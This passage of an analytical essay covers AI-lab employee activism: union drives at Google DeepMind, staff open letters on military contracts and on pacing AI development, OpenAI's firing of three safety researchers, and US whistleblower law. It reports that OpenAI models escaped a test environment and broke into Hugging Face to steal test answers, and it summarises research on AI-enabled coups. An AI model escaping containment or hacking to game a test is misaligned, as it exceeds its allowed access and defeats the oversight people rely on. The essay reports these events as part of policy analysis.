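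These points make the staff's motives look better, and many employees were probably sincere. But their alternative was to move to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would have had any control over their work, which seems a poor way to protect a mission that depended on such a board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that employees had been led to think the only choices were Altman's return or the company's collapse. When Leike resigned six months after the letter, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", his colleagues did not threaten to leave with him.

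### Belfield's argument and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

Belfield published his paper in February 2020, before the Facebook walkout and long before the OpenAI crisis. He argued that AI workers had succeeded for two reasons. First, they were in short supply, so companies could not easily replace those who left. Newly hired specialists could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Second, they shared a culture. They attended the same conferences, read the same papers and had similar views about responsible research, so they could agree on a demand and act on it. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

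He also expected some of this to change. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger field might be less united. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly. Boag and colleagues object that he relied on a handful of famous cases and did not explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. The criticism is fair, because Google's engineers were about as scarce in June 2018 as in November, yet they won some demands and lost others. The size of the concession each demand required from Google explains more of the difference than scarcity does.

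Protest has since become less common, or at least less visible. Abdalla searched US newspapers for political and workplace protests by employees of Google and Microsoft and found 153 up to March 2025, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. His count includes resignations, leaks and lawsuits. He concludes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more, but acknowledges that newspapers may simply have lost interest. Reis (2025) also says in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, but cites Abdalla for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

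*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 organisers in the United States, likewise describes retaliation as increasingly common. It also points out that many foreign employees hold visas tied to their employer. These employees cannot easily quit, even if their skills are scarce and they are well paid.

The best researchers still have plenty of choice about where to work. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced within a week that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Because such researchers are scarce, they have strong leverage to negotiate their own terms as individuals, but they put pressure on company policy only if they make demands together.

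Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to do that. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, after 98% of one union's members voted in favour, Middle East Eye reported. They want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its pledge on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Their wider campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

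Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, to represent about 1,000 employees. A union official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith, according to WIRED reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

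The campaign has had one small success. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts and published her employment agreement, which barred her from disparaging DeepMind for life. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is now looking to amend that clause. She also reports that it has had no layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing researchers, which supports Belfield's point about scarcity. But amending the clause would be a small concession, and Google has not given up its military work.

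Even if the union wins recognition, Google may not have to negotiate over employees' ethical demands. Google says recognition would oblige it to negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday. If that is right, employees would have to win their ethical demands by threatening to strike or leave, as they would without a union, though they would be better organised.

Failed protests may still help with that organisation. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that when technology workers took part in social activism, activism over pay and conditions became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together creates solidarity, and that the resulting conflict with management pushes people towards labour organising. But bad management could also cause both kinds of protest, so the timing alone does not prove their explanation.

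### When AI does more of the work

Belfield argued that an AI company could not operate with a skeleton crew. That is less true now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. If half of a lab's engineers stopped work, the rest could use coding agents to keep its products running and continue some of the research. An effective strike would have to include the people who direct the agents, check their output and decide which experiments to run. A small group of them, like the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap, might have more leverage than in 2018, while most of their colleagues would have less.

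Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, follows this trend much further. It is mainly about the seizure of state power, but its argument starts with the fact that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do all of the work and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and strikes might have no effect. In one of the report's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers ask for ethical limits on what it will do, but they lose to managers who argue that the limits would reduce productivity.

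The argument depends on AI that is better than top human experts in the relevant fields, and the three authors say the systems of early 2025 were well short of that. They also don't think such loyalty is inevitable. They recommend training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a lab's security or plant hidden loyalties in other models. Refusals by AI could then replace some of the protection that refusals by employees provide today. But a lab's leaders would have a large say in what its systems refuse, and they would be unlikely to train those systems to oppose a lawful but unpopular contract such as Maven or Nimbus.

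Automation would strengthen whoever formally controls a company, who may not be its chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had legal control of its models but needed the staff to run and improve them. With capable AI agents and a few dozen loyal employees, the directors might have been able to let the rest of the staff go to Microsoft. Automation would help a board that dismissed a chief executive for good safety reasons as much as it would help a reckless chief executive.

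The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. Liguori thinks the labs could not withstand a strike today, because models like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously. This is untested, since no frontier lab has yet faced a long strike.

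## Open letters by AI company staff and how employers responded

An open letter can succeed only by changing what people know or what they do next, because it does not interrupt an employer's work. It shows employees how many colleagues agree with them, which is hard to tell while most critics keep quiet. Knowing this makes it easier for them to strike or resign together. The letter also lets outsiders hear from people who have seen a company's systems and decisions up close. Managers or lawmakers who already want the same change can point to the signatures to support their case.

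Letters tend to fail when leaders are committed to a decision and don't expect worse consequences if they refuse to change it. They can ignore the letter, offer reassurance or punish the signatories. Between 2024 and 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote several letters against military work that their employers wanted. At best, these letters may have helped improve the terms of one contract. "Pacing the Frontier", which had more signatures than any of them, asked for something that OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

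### The DeepMind letter and "Right to Warn", 2024

On 16 May 2024, a month after the Nimbus sit-ins, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees wrote to its leaders about Google's contracts with military organisations. They made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to TIME, which saw a copy of the letter. They wanted DeepMind to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to its technology, and set up a body to keep them out in future.

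The signatories wrote that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns. This was plausible because those leaders had obtained a promise from Google in 2014 that nobody would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes. But DeepMind had since lost much of its independence, and Google's cloud division was selling its models to governments. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". The letter may have reached managers who agreed with it but could not grant its demands.

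Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of use. But Google employees had told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its cloud, which would make those terms hard to enforce. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

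In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", addressed to AI companies in general. Six of them stayed anonymous, as The Hill reported, and New York Post (2024) counted 11 from OpenAI. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to report risks
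- support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who speak out about risks

The letter had thirteen signatories, too few to show that many of their colleagues agreed. They relied instead on their inside knowledge, arguing that confidentiality agreements kept it from the public and that governments had little oversight of the companies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems, but did not address the letter's four requests. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May, after the news site Vox revealed them, so the letter did not prompt that change.

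### Letters against military use, 2026

Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt the same limits.

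Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear of being undercut by its rival, and that this could work only while people at each company didn't know where the other stood, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signatories tried to make refusal safer for each company by showing that staff at its rival wanted the same thing.

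The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total reached nearly 900 by 10 March. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees, so even that total was tiny relative to its workforce.

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI said its own contract protected them. But the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) allows the military to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes".

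On 2 March OpenAI added a clause barring the Pentagon from intentionally using its models to surveil people in the United States, including with personal data bought from brokers. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The new clause met much of the letter's demand on surveillance. The contract's ban on the AI independently directing autonomous weapons still applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. It also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and that its models would run only in the cloud.

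Staff protests probably contributed to the amendment, because it followed within days and Altman apologised to staff. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, and OpenAI kept the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They could tell judges how the government's action might harm the American AI industry. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

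Google's staff had less success. On 27 April more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work (figures from AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). They argued that refusing all such work was the only way to be sure Google's AI did no harm there, because staff would not know how the military was using it. They also asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and create an ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026).

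Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), which reported the employees' letter, appeared at about noon in Washington. Google signed the military deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter came too late to influence the negotiations, but Google's leaders had already heard the objections. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

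Google's contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful purpose". It lists domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control as unintended uses. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, and Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

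Refusing would have hurt Google far more than dropping Project Maven did in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the government had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them. Google had also made it harder for employees to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

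A week later, DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognise their unions. In Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), one researcher said that employees' leverage had always come from making controversial projects so costly that "they are not worth it".

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was an open letter by employees of several rival AI companies. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development,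 and made no demands of their employers.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

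Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the size of each company:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The number of OpenAI staff who signed later reached 394, according to a count by three researchers the company dismissed that autumn. Anthropic had the highest share of staff sign, perhaps because they worry more about the risks, or because it is easier to sign a letter the chief executive has also signed.

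OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Before the letter, a researcher who wanted a slowdown could not easily tell how many people at competing labs agreed. The letter made it public that senior people at four of the main developers wanted at least the option to slow down.

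The letter's broad support depended on its cautious wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views of the danger sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many AI staff want governments to prepare, but weak evidence of how many would slow their own company's work.

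Facebook's employees opposed a decision that Mark Zuckerberg had publicly defended, and he would have had to back down to satisfy them. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", which committed neither company to anything. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore does not show whether employees can overrule their leaders.

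### From the petition to Congress

Executives had started to talk about slowing AI development before the letter came out. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day of the letter, he said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development.

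In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

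By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the petition because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But the signatories had asked for international tools, and limiting only American companies would not remove the competitive pressure from abroad that they described.

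The letter may not have caused the later statements or the bills. The breach at Hugging Face alarmed executives and politicians directly, and the government was already restricting new models before the letter. The letter's most likely effect was to make it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, because its more than 1,000 signatures reduced their worry that staff who wanted to build faster would resist.

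### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach. OpenAI said at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

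On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). They gave a separate account of each case:

- **Korbak** wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The letter maintains that he followed the rules as they stood, while OpenAI was still developing policies for an unprecedented investigation.
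- **Balesni** had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes him as removing sensitive details before sharing material and checking with his managers.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and she reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

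They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details.

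The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The researchers' account is much more specific, but they are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI claims to know of more than they describe. Both sides may also be sincerely describing much the same conduct. Korbak's contact with METR was safety work, but OpenAI could regard the way he handled it as a breach of confidentiality.

There is no good reason to think OpenAI fired them over "Pacing the Frontier". The company had endorsed the petition, and its chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety had signed it. Korbak and colleagues mention the petition only to credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

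The dismissals may still discourage dissent. When Facebook fired Brandon Dail in 2020, it gave a specific reason that he did not dispute, so his colleagues could see what to avoid, whereas OpenAI's staff have to guess. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its models open to monitoring, and honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that it encouraged critical debate about safety.

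### What the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, provided no law or contract forbids their actual reason. The main protection for collective protest is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It covers most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers who had walked out of a machine shop because it was too cold. The Act excludes supervisors, so many of the directors and vice-presidents who signed these letters probably have no protection under it.

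It is unclear how far the National Labor Relations Act protects protests over product decisions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A protest about a president's Facebook post or a military contract looks more like those leaflets than like a complaint about working conditions, such as a cold workshop. But in 1978 the court held that employees may also appeal to lawmakers and the public on matters that affect them as employees. A demand for the right to refuse military work on moral grounds concerns working conditions fairly directly. "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to classify, because automated research could threaten its signatories' jobs but the letter is about public safety.

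The Act generally does not protect employees who occupy their employer's premises, as the Nimbus protesters did, or who refuse part of their work while drawing full pay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a narrower group of employees, those responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

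SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, one of the requests in "Right to Warn". The letter may have helped build support for this requirement, but the legislative effort was already under way. California's Senate had passed an earlier bill with whistleblower protections two weeks before the letter appeared.

SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, other AI companies or journalists. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his contact with METR, the law would probably not help him unless he had also reported such a danger or violation to one of the permitted recipients.
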